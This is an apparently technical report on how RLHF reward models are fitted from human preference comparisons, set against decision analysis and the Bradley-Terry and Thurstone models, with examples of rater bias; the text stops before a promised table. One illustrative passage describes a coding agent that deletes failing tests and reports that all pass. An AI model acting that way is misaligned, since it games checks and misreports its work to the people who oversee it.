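# Learning from human preference comparisons and its relation to utility elicitation

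## Preference data for tuning models, and three older fields that study preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, so that its outputs score highly on a function fitted to human judgments. Most of these judgments are preference comparisons, in which a person reads two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good essay or sound medical advice, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. Economists, decision analysts and computer scientists had already spent decades turning such judgments into numbers, under stated assumptions about who judges, what they judge and what the result is for. RLHF borrows much of their mathematics but may not satisfy the same assumptions.

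### From one rater's judgment to a tuned model

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has hurt his back, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for him. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so the developer can draw two different responses to this prompt. The first is a 150-word warning not to combine the two drugs, because together they raise the risk of bleeding, with a suggestion to ask a pharmacist for an alternative. The second is 600 words long. It opens with sympathy, explains what usually causes back pain, offers some stretches, and mentions the bleeding risk in the ninth of eleven points. A rater, someone the developer pays to judge responses, reads both with a page of instructions beside her. She is not a doctor, and she finds the second response kinder and more thorough, so she marks it "slightly better".

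Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, with no tie, that Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude. In training, developers usually discard the strength of her preference and keep a single bit, here "second over first", so slight and overwhelming preferences are treated the same. The preferred response may only be the less bad of the two, and Lambert points out that sometimes every response on offer is wrong.

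The next step is to fit a reward model, a neural network that assigns a single score to a prompt and response. Developers typically start with a copy of the language model and change it to output a score instead of the next word. For each comparison, training adjusts the network to score the chosen response above the rejected one. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one response over another depends on the difference between their scores. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which set the pattern for the field, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. After training, the network can score any response, including the vast majority that no rater will ever see.

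Then comes the tuning. The language model writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. In symbols, the developer looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response that π writes to it, r the reward model's score and E the average over prompts and responses. The second term is a brake. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets the price of moving. Developers need the brake because the score is only a stand-in for quality, and a strong optimizer will find text that scores well and reads badly. The score also arrives once, for the response as a whole. If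 the second response about warfarin earns a high number, the signal carries no trace of which of its eleven points earned it. Direct preference optimization, published in 2023, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the chosen and rejected pairs themselves, with the same objective in view.

Developers often repeat this loop several times, because comparisons are most useful when they cover the kind of text the current model writes. Meta collected the comparisons for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor as costing around $500,000 and delivering weekly batches over about six weeks, with much of the early data discarded.

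### Three older ways of asking people what they prefer

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a set of methods for choosing, ranking or sorting options that people judge on several criteria. Suppose an analyst uses it to help a family choose among five flats. In the procedure that Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) describe in their two-part survey, *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, the analyst helps the family settle its criteria before anyone compares two flats. The family might choose rent, travel time, number of bedrooms and street noise. They must know whether more or less of each is better, and the criteria should together cover everything that matters without counting anything twice. If one flat is worse than another on every criterion, the analyst can rule it out without asking about the family's tastes.

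Each of the four remaining flats is better than the others in some respect, so the analyst now needs the family's preferences. She can ask about trade-offs directly, such as how much more rent they would pay to save ten minutes a day. Hüllermeier and Słowiński report that people find such questions hard. As a sign of the difficulty, they note that by 1967 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn could list twenty-four methods for estimating simple additive utilities. Alternatively, she can ask the family to compare a few flats they know well and then fit a function that reproduces their answers, which is similar to what a reward model does. Either way, she shows them the resulting ranking. They may object, realize that noise bothers them less than they had said, and change an answer. Many in the field believe that this process partly forms the preferences it records. It ends when the family accepts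 a recommendation or decides to pose the problem differently.

Utility elicitation is the part of decision analysis in which an analyst questions a decision-maker to build a numerical function that represents their preferences. The options are courses of action, often with uncertain consequences. One of the flats, for example, is a bargain, but the landlord may sell it within the year. The analyst has to know how the family feels about risk as well as rent, so she asks some questions about gambles, such as whether they would rather have the middling flat for certain or an even chance of the best one and the worst. She builds a utility function from the answers and recommends the action with the highest expected utility. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe decision analysis as assuming an ideally rational decision-maker and aiming at an "objectively" best recommendation (the quotation marks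 are theirs). The advice succeeds if it follows from the family's own answers and beliefs.

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning concerned mainly with prediction. It often learns from ratings, purchases and clicks, without asking anyone questions. One well-known method from 2002 treated a click on a search result as a preference for that page over the nearby results the user had passed over. The options are items described by a list of features, such as a red wine's acidity, density and sulfates. A property website with a million visitors could use such methods to rank flats for our family without asking them anything, and its engineers would consider the ranking successful if it matched choices they had held back from the training data.

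The rater comparing the two answers about warfarin does not quite fit any of these roles. The developer asks her a question, as an analyst would, but she does not take warfarin or have back pain, and she will not act on the advice. The developer pools her judgment with thousands of others, much as clicks are pooled, but unlike the person who clicks, she follows someone else's instructions about what to prefer.

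### RLHF beside preference learning and MCDA

In the second part of their survey, Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) compare preference learning with MCDA under thirteen headings. They compare concepts and run no experiments because, they argue, the two fields share no context of use and there is no objective truth to score them against. Five of the headings bear directly on RLHF. The last column below was added to their table for this report. It draws on Lambert's account of RLHF practice and on Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, who put the agreement between people and reward models at roughly 60 to 75 percent.

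| | Preference learning | MCDA | RLHF (column added here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning target | A population; the model should generalize across individuals | One decision-maker, or a well-identified group | Usually one score for everybody, fitted to the pooled judgments of raters who are mostly not the eventual users |
| Representation of options | Features, often many and generic; sometimes structured objects | A small set of carefully built criteria, each with a better direction | The raw text of prompt and response; no named criteria |
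| Nature of the data | Noisy, and treated as random draws | Few answers; the analyst corrects inconsistencies or handles them explicitly | Noisy; one bit per comparison; disagreement between raters usually counts as noise |
| Model assumptions | Often weak, with large data sets to compensate | Stronger, with an axiomatic basis | Weak about what makes a response good, strong about how a rater chooses |
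| Validation | Accuracy on held-out data | The decision-maker's satisfaction, which is hard to measure; checks of robustness | Accuracy on held-out comparisons, then the quality of the tuned model |

On the first three rows, RLHF looks like preference learning with unusually long options. The fourth row fits less neatly. A neural network can represent almost any pattern in text, so the developer assumes almost nothing about what good medical advice looks like. But the fitting rule makes two strong assumptions about the rater: that each response has one score for her, and that only the difference between two scores affects her choice. An analyst who makes equally strong assumptions about the family can see how they react to the ranking, whereas in the usual RLHF set-up the raters never see the scores.

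The last row matters even more. A wine merchant whose model predicts held-out choices well has more or less what she wanted. A developer with an accurate reward model still has to tune the language model, and tuning pushes it toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of text that were rare or absent in the test set. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

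Hüllermeier and Słowiński distinguish between prediction and prescription in machine learning generally. A diagnosis is a prediction, which can be right or wrong because the disease exists whether or not anyone diagnoses it. A therapy is a prescription that somebody decides on, and there may be no true answer for an algorithm to find. The reward model makes a prediction, since there is a fact about which response the rater chose. Tuning then uses that prediction as a prescription for how the chatbot should answer patients. Hüllermeier and Słowiński also observe that preference learning has been used less in safety-critical domains, except where a human expert can check and correct the output. No expert checks the chatbot's response before the man with the bad back reads it.

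Their table describes typical cases, but the fields overlap more in practice. MCDA increasingly works from records of past choices, and machine learning still uses simple models with strong assumptions, such as logistic regression.

### From comparing game play to comparing text

Tuning models on preference data resembles preference learning partly because it descends from that field. In 1989 Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network on pairs of states, each labeled to show which state was preferable. The network had two identical halves, one for each state, and after training, one half could score a single state on its own. A reward model similarly learns from pairs of responses and then scores individual ones.

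Reinforcement learning algorithms find behavior that maximizes a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a suitable reward. An early line of work, beginning with a system called TAMER, had people score an agent's actions as it went along. Preference-based reinforcement learning asked them for comparisons instead, and Hüllermeier and Słowiński distinguish two ways of using these. One is to learn a ranking of the actions available to the agent in each situation without assuming an underlying score, as Fürnkranz and colleagues did in 2012. The other is to assume a score, as Akrour and colleagues did the same year when they estimated how good each whole policy was and searched for policies with high estimates.

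Christiano and colleagues took the second approach in 2017, in work that most accounts treat as the start of RLHF. People compared clips of agents playing Atari games. The researchers fitted a network to these choices, used it as the reward function, and alternated between collecting comparisons and training the agent. This was attractive because an agent can train on a learned reward function for a long time without further human labor. But using a single score was a design choice, and researchers had already proposed a method without one.

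OpenAI researchers applied the approach to language models in 2019, at first with raters picking the best of four continuations. Later summarization projects had raters compare pairs. InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions in 2022, and OpenAI said it had used the same method to train ChatGPT when it launched at the end of that year. In a game, each action changes the situation for the next one, but the standard RLHF set-up treats a prompt and its whole response as a complete episode. What a patient does with medical advice, for example, is therefore outside the problem. Lambert and colleagues trace the main risk of the method to this move from control problems to language. Essays have no equivalent of the Atari game score that researchers can use to check a fitted reward.

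### What human comparisons are still for

In early 2023, people who talked about tuning a chatbot meant little more than RLHF. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, and several other signals have replaced some of the feedback that raters once gave.

When a mathematics problem has a known answer or a coding task comes with tests, a program can check the response, so no preference judgment is needed. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and considers it, along with reasoning training generally, the main area of innovation in tuning. DeepSeek trained its R1 model for a long run on automatically checked problems, then added a final stage that combined such problems with reward models for general preferences. Where no program can check the answer, developers have begun to use rubrics, which are lists of requirements written for one prompt. A language model often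 writes the rubric, and another grades the response against it. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Five of its ten items are hard rules, such as "exactly five distinct artifacts", and the other five are looser principles, such as clarity.

AI feedback, in which a language model does the comparing, is the most direct alternative to human raters. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and that one from a leading model costs less than a cent. Some early studies concluded that AI feedback could replace people entirely, but they mostly tested chat. Later work with broader tests got better results by sending the difficult cases to human raters and the rest to a model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little bias, while model comparisons are consistent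 but more biased. This rule deserves some caution, because Lambert also writes extensively about how human raters favor long, flattering and neatly formatted answers.

People still do the work that is hardest to specify or check. They judge tone and style, judge tasks at the edge of what models can do, and supply the ground truth for evaluations. Lambert also reports that the leading laboratories regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. His account is an informed practitioner's interpretation of an industry that publishes little, and he says that nobody outside it knows the balance of human and AI comparisons in the newest models. He also says that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Evaluation is easier to observe. According to Lambert, Arena, a website where visitors compare answers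 from two anonymous models, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling such tests to companies.

A developer who replaces the human rater with a language model can still reduce each of the model's judgments to one bit and fit the same reward model to it. Assumptions about how comparisons turn into scores therefore matter even to a developer who has stopped hiring raters. Rubrics are a larger change because they list their criteria in advance, as the family with the analyst did.

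### The claim that the axioms fail

The usual justification for representing preferences with a single number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences obey a few axioms, then a utility function represents them, and choosing well means maximizing its expected value. Lambert says RLHF relies on this result to justify fitting a scalar reward, but he tells his students that "essentially none" of its conditions hold in RLHF. He gives four reasons. Preferences change, both during the rating work and after it. They depend on context and framing. For complex options they can be intransitive, so that a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They also have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one.

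That is the strongest version of the claim, and it comes from a lecture slide. In the book, Lambert says only that the theorem's assumptions are "challenged" in RLHF. Both the book and the 2023 paper say that measured preferences "may not be" transitive.

The four reasons also differ in kind. Intransitivity directly contradicts an axiom, though the lecture gives no figure for how often raters are intransitive. Having many dimensions does not by itself contradict any axiom. The family cares about rent, noise and bedrooms, and MCDA can still build one value function for them if their trade-offs are regular enough. A rater whose taste drifts between Monday and Friday might satisfy every axiom on both days, and the problem comes from pooling the two days' answers. No rater in the standard set-up ever faces a gamble, so the axioms about gambles become relevant, if at all, when the developer maximizes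 an average score.

Lambert also argues that RLHF and its relatives are core stages of training that developers cannot easily omit. If both claims are right, either the method needs much less than the theorem requires, or it is producing errors that the usual evaluations do not detect.

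## From choices between pairs to a numerical score

The single bit that a developer keeps from each comparison records which of two responses was preferred, but not by how much. Classical methods estimate the size of the difference from the inconsistency in people's answers. When people compare the same two things many times, their answers often differ, and the closer the two things are in value, the more evenly the answers split. A split of 55 to 45 suggests a small difference, and a split of 95 to 5 suggests a large one. Converting a split into a numerical difference requires an assumption about where the inconsistency comes from. Reward models use an assumption that goes back to 1920s psychology.

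### Scores plus noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure things like handwriting, children's drawings and English compositions, for which no ruler exists. He supposed that a specimen strikes an observer as more or less excellent each time she looks at it, and that this impression fluctuates around a most common value, which is the specimen's score. Shown two specimens, she prefers whichever seems better at that moment. His law is

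S₁ − S₂ = z · √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the scores, s₁ and s₂ measure how much each impression fluctuates, and ρ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The number z comes from the normal curve and depends on how often she prefers specimen 1: it is 0 for 50 percent, 0.67 for 75 percent and 1.28 for 90 percent.

The problem has no solution in this form, because every new pair adds an unknown correlation. Thurstone worked through five cases, each with more assumptions than the last. The correlation could be positive, since an observer in a generous mood sees both specimens as better than usual, or negative, since a very fine specimen makes its neighbor look worse. For complex specimens such as handwriting, he thought it safe to set the correlation to zero. In the simplest version, Case V, all impressions also fluctuate equally, and the gap between two scores is √2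 · z. Case V, which he recommended for "rather coarse scaling", is the closest of the five to what a reward model assumes.

As part of the scale's definition, Thurstone spaced the specimens so that impressions of each would follow a normal curve. He called the result "at best an artificial construct". He thought an experiment could show whether one spacing worked for all the specimens at once, but admitted that he had no such proof.

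Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at a similar model in 1952. Bradley's interest came from taste tests, where tasters tire quickly and can manage only a few samples at a time. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes it, each item has a positive worth w, and the probability that a taster prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

Ernst Zermelo had used the same formula for chess players in 1929, and others rediscovered it later. If we write each worth as w = eʳ and call r the score, the formula becomes the logistic function of the difference in scores:

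P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived this formula without mentioning noise. He assumed that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available, an assumption called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows that every option has a positive weight, and the chance of choosing it from any set is its weight divided by the total weight of the set. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model. The Plackett-Luce model, which Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe, extends it to rankings by using the rule to choose the best option, then the best of the remainder, and so on.

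Thurstone's approach leads to the same place if we change the shape of his noise. A random utility model gives each option a fixed score, adds fresh noise at every choice, and lets the higher total win. Let the noise follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose probability of falling below t is exp(−e^−t). Then A wins whenever its total is some number t and B's total is below t. Adding up over all possible values of t gives

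P(A beats B) = ∫ e^−(t − r_A) · exp(−e^−(t − r_A)) · exp(−e^−(t − r_B)) dt

Substitute u = e^−t and the integral simplifies to

∫₀^∞ e^r_A · exp(−u(e^r_A + e^r_B)) du = e^r_A / (e^r_A + e^r_B)

which is Bradley and Terry's formula. A third option adds a third term to the denominator and produces Luce's rule.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews the many arguments that lead to this model and adds one based on simplicity. Under plausible constraints, the Bradley–Terry model maximizes a measure of how simple a model of paired comparisons is. These arguments are good reasons to try the model first, but they aren't evidence that people comparing two pages of medical advice choose as the model predicts.

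### Three responses and two kinds of noise

Suppose raters prefer response A to response B 75 percent of the time, and B to C 75 percent of the time. Both odds are 3 to 1, so each gap in score is ln 3, or about 1.10. Scores lie on a line, so the gap between A and C is the sum, about 2.20. That gap corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 90 percent of the time. In Luce's terms the weights are 9, 3 and 1, and raters who see all three responses should pick A in 9 of 13 cases, or 69 percent of the time.

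With Thurstone's normal noise, 75 percent corresponds to z = 0.674. Two such steps add up to 1.349, which corresponds to 91 percent. A researcher would need roughly 3,000 judgments of A against C to distinguish this from 90 percent with any confidence, even if she already knew the other two percentages exactly. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice, and compares the choice between them to that between logit and probit curves in biology.

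The logistic and normal models differ more when the gap in scores is large. In a chain of five responses, each preferred to the next 75 percent of the time, the logistic model gives the bottom response a 1.2 percent chance of beating the top one, and the normal model gives it about 0.35 percent. Data on such one-sided pairs can rarely settle which model is right, so the meaning of a large score gap depends largely on the assumed shape of the noise.

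Either way, the figure for A and C is a prediction about a comparison that nobody has made. The assumption lets a developer use comparisons of other pairs to work out how any two responses would fare against each other.

### The loss that fits a reward model

A developer has a list of single choices instead of percentages. For each choice, write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the response the rater chose and y⁻ for the one she rejected. With r as the reward model's score, training minimizes the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of her choice,

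loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

averaged over the data. As Lambert shows, this is ordinary maximum likelihood: the best parameters are those that make the recorded choices most probable.

If the network scores two responses equally, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, whichever the rater chose. If it scores the chosen response higher by 1.10, the loss falls to 0.29, and if it scores the rejected one higher by 1.10, the loss rises to 1.39. Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, in proportion to the probability the network had assigned to the opposite choice, so surprising choices have the most influence. When three raters in four prefer A to B, these pushes balance at a gap of ln 3, or 1.10. With enough single choices, the loss therefore recovers the right gap.

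A small extra layer computes the score from the network's internal state at the end of the response. Lambert writes that developers usually make only one pass through the data because further passes lead to overfitting.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The loss contains only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to the warfarin question and subtracting 2 from the score of every poem about autumn would leave each probability unchanged. A trained network will still produce definite scores for the advice and the poem, but the comparisons provide no information about how those scores relate.

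An extra constant for each prompt does no harm in the tuning step described earlier, because it raises the average score of every candidate model equally. Direct preference optimization relies on the same fact. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sets out a derivation in which the reward includes a term that depends only on the prompt and would be very hard to compute, but this term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The constant does matter if a developer keeps every response that scores above 1, whatever the prompt, because the comparisons never established how scores for different prompts relate to each other.

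The scale is also a convention, because doubling both the scores and the noise leaves raters' choices unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the size of the noise in advance, so a gap of 1.10 means only that raters choose the higher-scored response 75 percent of the time. The same gap may not matter equally to people in medical advice and in poetry.

Unequal noise causes a subtler problem, which Thurstone worked through in another article, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. He imagined three specimens, A, B and C, with B's impression fluctuating 1.5 times as much as A's, and C's 1.5 times as much as B's. He placed B one unit above A, and C 1.5 units above B. Observers would then prefer B to A 71 percent of the time, and C to B just as often. A fit that assumes equal noise would give two equal gaps, even though the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B.

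A direct comparison of A and C would barely expose the mistake, because his law predicts that observers would prefer C 84.5 percent of the time, and assuming equal noise gives 86.6 percent. Long responses give a rater many things to notice or miss, so there is little reason to expect her impression of an eleven-point answer to vary exactly as much as her impression of a short warning.

### From four products to millions of texts

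Bradley illustrates his model with a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters made 372 judgments but never compared versions 3 and 4. The fitted worths of the four versions were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, so the model predicts that 62 percent of tasters would prefer version 3 to version 4. This prediction is possible because tasters had compared both with versions 1 and 2. If they had only compared 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the model could not have compared a version in one pair with a version in the other.

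With this many judgments, Bradley could also test the model. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80 percent, and the fitted worths imply 83 percent. Across all the pairs, he found no reason to doubt the model. He says it usually fits well in food technology and consumer testing. When it does not, one or more of the products often has a characteristic that the others lack, which seems to sway tasters whenever that product is in the pair. Responses from a language model often differ in this way, because one may contain a table, another a joke, and another a refusal.

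Thurstone, too, expected an observer to judge each pair often enough to yield a proportion. He also accepted a group of people who each judged the pair once, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features.

In RLHF there may be millions of distinct texts, and one rater typically judges each pair once, so the observed proportion for almost every pair is 0 or 100 percent. If the developer gave each text its own free score, as Bradley did with the four products, maximum likelihood would push every chosen response infinitely far above the one it was chosen over. Bradley treats infinite gaps as a special problem that does not usually arise in applications, but they would be normal here.

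The developer has to share information across texts instead. One simple statistical method is A. Springall's version of the model, in which the logarithm of an item's worth is a weighted sum of its measured properties (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Bradley–Terry model*). A food technologist who had estimated the weights for sugar and salt could then score a recipe that nobody had tasted. Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out that with linear scores, learning from comparisons reduces to a standard classification problem on the differences between items' features. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that derives its own properties from the text. Its score for the short warning about warfarin depends on one rater's verdict and on thousands of verdicts about other texts that were brief, cautious or blunt.

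Unlike the taste test, this requires assuming that texts the network represents in similar ways should get similar scores. The network might represent a text with a bleeding warning in the first sentence much like one with the same warning in the ninth point, even though the difference could matter a great deal to the patient.

It also rules out Bradley's test, which compares predicted and observed proportions for each pair and becomes unreliable when a pair has few judgments. Accuracy on held-out comparisons can't replace that test, because it depends only on which response scores higher and would be the same for any other rising curve as for the logistic one. A developer can do somewhat better by collecting all the held-out pairs for which the model gives one response a 75 percent chance of being chosen, and checking that raters chose that response in about three quarters of them. But this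 checks only the average over many pairs, so opposite errors on individual pairs can cancel out.

### When a set of scores exists

Most theory about the Bradley-Terry model assumes that true scores exist and asks how quickly a fit finds them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data and ask what they contain. A data set is a collection of triples: a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. Write P(x, y, y′) for the probability that a triple drawn from the data has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The conditional preference distribution is then

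ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

It is the share of comparisons between y and y′ in which y was preferred. It is defined for any pair in the data, whether or not the responses have scores.

The Bradley-Terry model can represent these shares exactly when the odds for every pair factorize, meaning that some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

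The score is ln h. In the example with A, B and C, the odds were 3, 3 and 9, so h can be 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. Suppose instead that raters prefer A to C only 75 percent of the time. Then h(A) must be nine times h(C) to match the first two comparisons but three times h(C) to match the third, so no scores fit all three.

A rater who always knows which response is better, but clicks the wrong button a quarter of the time, would produce exactly these figures. Her preferences have a clear order, but her choices violate the assumption that mistakes become rarer as the gap between the responses grows.

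Pukdee and colleagues connect the factorization to the way triples arise. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the winners come from one distribution p₊ and the losers from another distribution p₋, independently of each other. Then the odds factorize automatically, and the score is

r(x, y) = ln( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) )

A developer can bring this about deliberately, for instance by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. The Bradley-Terry model then holds exactly, but the score measures how much more likely the strong model was to write the text than the weak one, which may not reflect anyone's preferences. If the strong model writes longer answers, for example, length will tend to raise the score even if no reader prefers longer answers.

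The converse is weaker. If the Bradley-Terry model represents the shares, then some process with independent winners and losers would produce the same shares, but the actual data may have come from a different process. Ordinary RLHF data are an example. Suppose the language model writes two responses independently and the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The probability of a triple then includes the factor 1/(e^r(x, y) + e^r(x, y′)), which cannot be split into one factor for the winner and one for the loser, so the winner and loser are dependent even though the model is exactly right.

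This matters for the diagnostic proposed by Pukdee and colleagues, who suggest that strong dependence between winners and losers is a warning that the model may not suit the data. Their example is a winning response made by editing the losing one. The warning is sound there, because an edited text that always appears as the winner over its original has infinite odds of winning, which no finite scores can produce. But dependence alone does not show that the model is unsuitable. Pukdee and colleagues also acknowledge that testing for dependence may be difficult with data as complex as text.

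### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Minimizing the loss always produces scores, whether or not the odds factorize. Pukdee and colleagues prove that

average loss = constant + Z · E[ KL( ω(y ≻ y′ | x) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) ) ]

Here Z is a fixed positive number. KL is the same divergence as in the tuning objective, and it compares the share in the data with the model's probability for each pair. The average E runs over pairs of responses and counts each pair as often as it appears in the data. If suitable scores exist, the divergence can reach zero, and the fit reproduces the share for every pair that raters compared. Otherwise, the fit finds the Bradley-Terry model nearest to the data, an operation called projection.

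What counts as "nearest" depends on how often raters compared each pair, because those frequencies are the weights. The table shows the predictions of a Bradley-Terry fit with a free score for each response, for the raters who prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 75 percent of the time each. It assumes plenty of data and equal numbers of comparisons of A with B and B with C.

| Comparisons of A with C | Predicted: A over B | Predicted: B over C | Predicted: A over C |
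|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| As many as for each other pair | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| Ten times as many as for each other pair | 64% | 64% | 76% |

The raters are the same in every row. More data would not remove the differences between rows, because each row is already the exact solution for its own mix of pairs.

Scores can also look normal when the model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues showed this with artificial data on 16 items whose true scores they knew. They made a data set that obeyed the Bradley-Terry model, then altered it in cycles, so that a beat b, b beat c and c beat a slightly more often than the scores implied. Each item gained as many wins as it lost, so the best-fitting scores did not change. Bradley had shown that when the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, these scores depend only on each item's total wins.

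With 131,072 comparisons, the networks came about equally close to the original scores on both data sets. But their predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the unaltered data and 6.6 points on the altered data. A developer who looked only at the scores would not have noticed this difference.

The three responses are in the right order in every row of the table. With other preferences, even the order can depend on which pairs raters compare. Suppose the warfarin question has three answers: the short warning, the long answer, and a copy of the long answer with a wrong dose. Raters prefer the short warning to the long answer 55 percent of the time. They prefer the short warning to the flawed copy only 60 percent of the time, because few of them spot the wrong dose without the original beside it. When they compare the long answer with its flawed copy, the dose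 is the only difference, and 95 percent choose the original.

If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fit gives the long answer the highest score and predicts that 59 percent of raters will prefer it to the short warning, although 55 percent prefer the short warning. If nobody compares the long answer with its copy, the short warning gets the highest score.

Thurstone's law accounts for this error with a term for the correlation between a rater's impressions of the two texts. When the texts are nearly identical, the impressions rise and fall together, so the noise mostly cancels and a small difference decides the choice. A gap that produces a 75 percent preference when the impressions are uncorrelated produces a 98 percent preference when the correlation is 0.9. The Bradley-Terry model omits this correlation, so fitting it to the 95 percent preference produces a very large gap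 and raises the long answer's score accordingly. Developers who create losing responses by damaging good ones collect many comparisons of this kind.

In the standard set-up, the language model that writes the responses mostly determines how often each pair appears. When the developer tunes that model and gathers a new round of comparisons, the mix of pairs changes. Unless the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the fitted scores can change too, even if every rater would judge every pair as before.

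## Whether the rater knows what is being compared

The raters who overlooked the wrong dose in the warfarin example did not know what that response could do to a patient. By contrast, an analyst helping the family choose a flat gives them a performance table, with a row for each flat and a column for each criterion, before she asks for any preferences. If a consequence is uncertain, as with the landlord who may sell, she describes the possible outcomes and how likely they are. The older methods assume that anyone who states a preference knows this much about each option.

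If the analyst has copied the wrong rent into the table, she can correct it and recompute the ranking without asking the family anything new, because she keeps the facts about the flats separate from the family's tastes. A rater has no such table and has to work out how accurate, complete and safe a response is by reading it. Her single click combines what she believes about the response with what she values, so the developer cannot tell from it whether she didn't notice a false claim or didn't mind it.

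### What a hidden error does to the score

Suppose one answer to the warfarin question is correct but plain. The other is better organized and more reassuring, and it includes the false claim that ibuprofen is safe as long as the man takes it with food. Raters who notice the false claim choose the plain answer, and raters who miss it choose the polished one. If 30 percent notice, the polished answer wins 70 percent of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it above the correct answer by

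ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

Hiring more raters of the same kind does not help, because their mistakes all favor the polished but flawed answer and so don't cancel out when averaged. With 100 raters, the share who choose that answer will usually fall between 61 and 79 percent. With 10,000, it will fall between 69 and 71 percent, which gives the developer a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Taking a majority vote makes matters worse, because a single rater picks the flawed answer 70 percent of the time and a majority of five picks it 84 percent of the time.

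A hidden error also does more harm when the raters who miss it strongly prefer the response for other reasons. If the 70 percent of raters who miss the false claim prefer the polished answer only 60 percent of the time, it wins 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of comparisons, and the correct answer gets the higher score.

Sometimes a rater cannot find the error however carefully she reads, because she sees only part of what determines the outcome. Researchers call such a problem partially observable. Suppose two coding agents each finish a task and write a short report. The first reports that three tests still fail. The second has deleted the three failing tests and reports that all tests pass. A rater who sees only the reports will prefer the second agent's work. She could discover the deletion from a full log of the agent's commands, but the log might be far longer than the report.

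### Length, tone and agreement

Raters who cannot easily check a response may judge it by what they can see, and length is the easiest feature to see. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well raters' choices could be predicted by always picking the longer answer. On WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions, this rule was right only 55.7 percent of the time. A reward model trained on WebGPT did little better, at 61.5 percent, and its scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, barely better than chance. The reward model was small by current standards, and a larger one might learn more from the same data.

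Raters may reasonably prefer longer answers, which often contain more useful information. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters chose the response built to be better 66.9 percent of the time, and length accounted for about two thirds of their advantage over chance. Those responses were also longer, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether raters were rewarding length or quality. Correcting for length can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two such corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer response.

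*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that longer answers are less accurate, mainly because a model runs out of facts it has learned well and starts adding speculative details. A rater who rewards length without checking the extra details therefore also rewards errors. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of the same content as text and as audio, and found that listeners were less sensitive to length than readers. Part of the readers' preference may come from seeing a long text, although listeners may also just remember less of a long answer.

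A confident tone affects raters more directly, because it changes whether they notice errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample of the responses themselves. The table gives the share of responses in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

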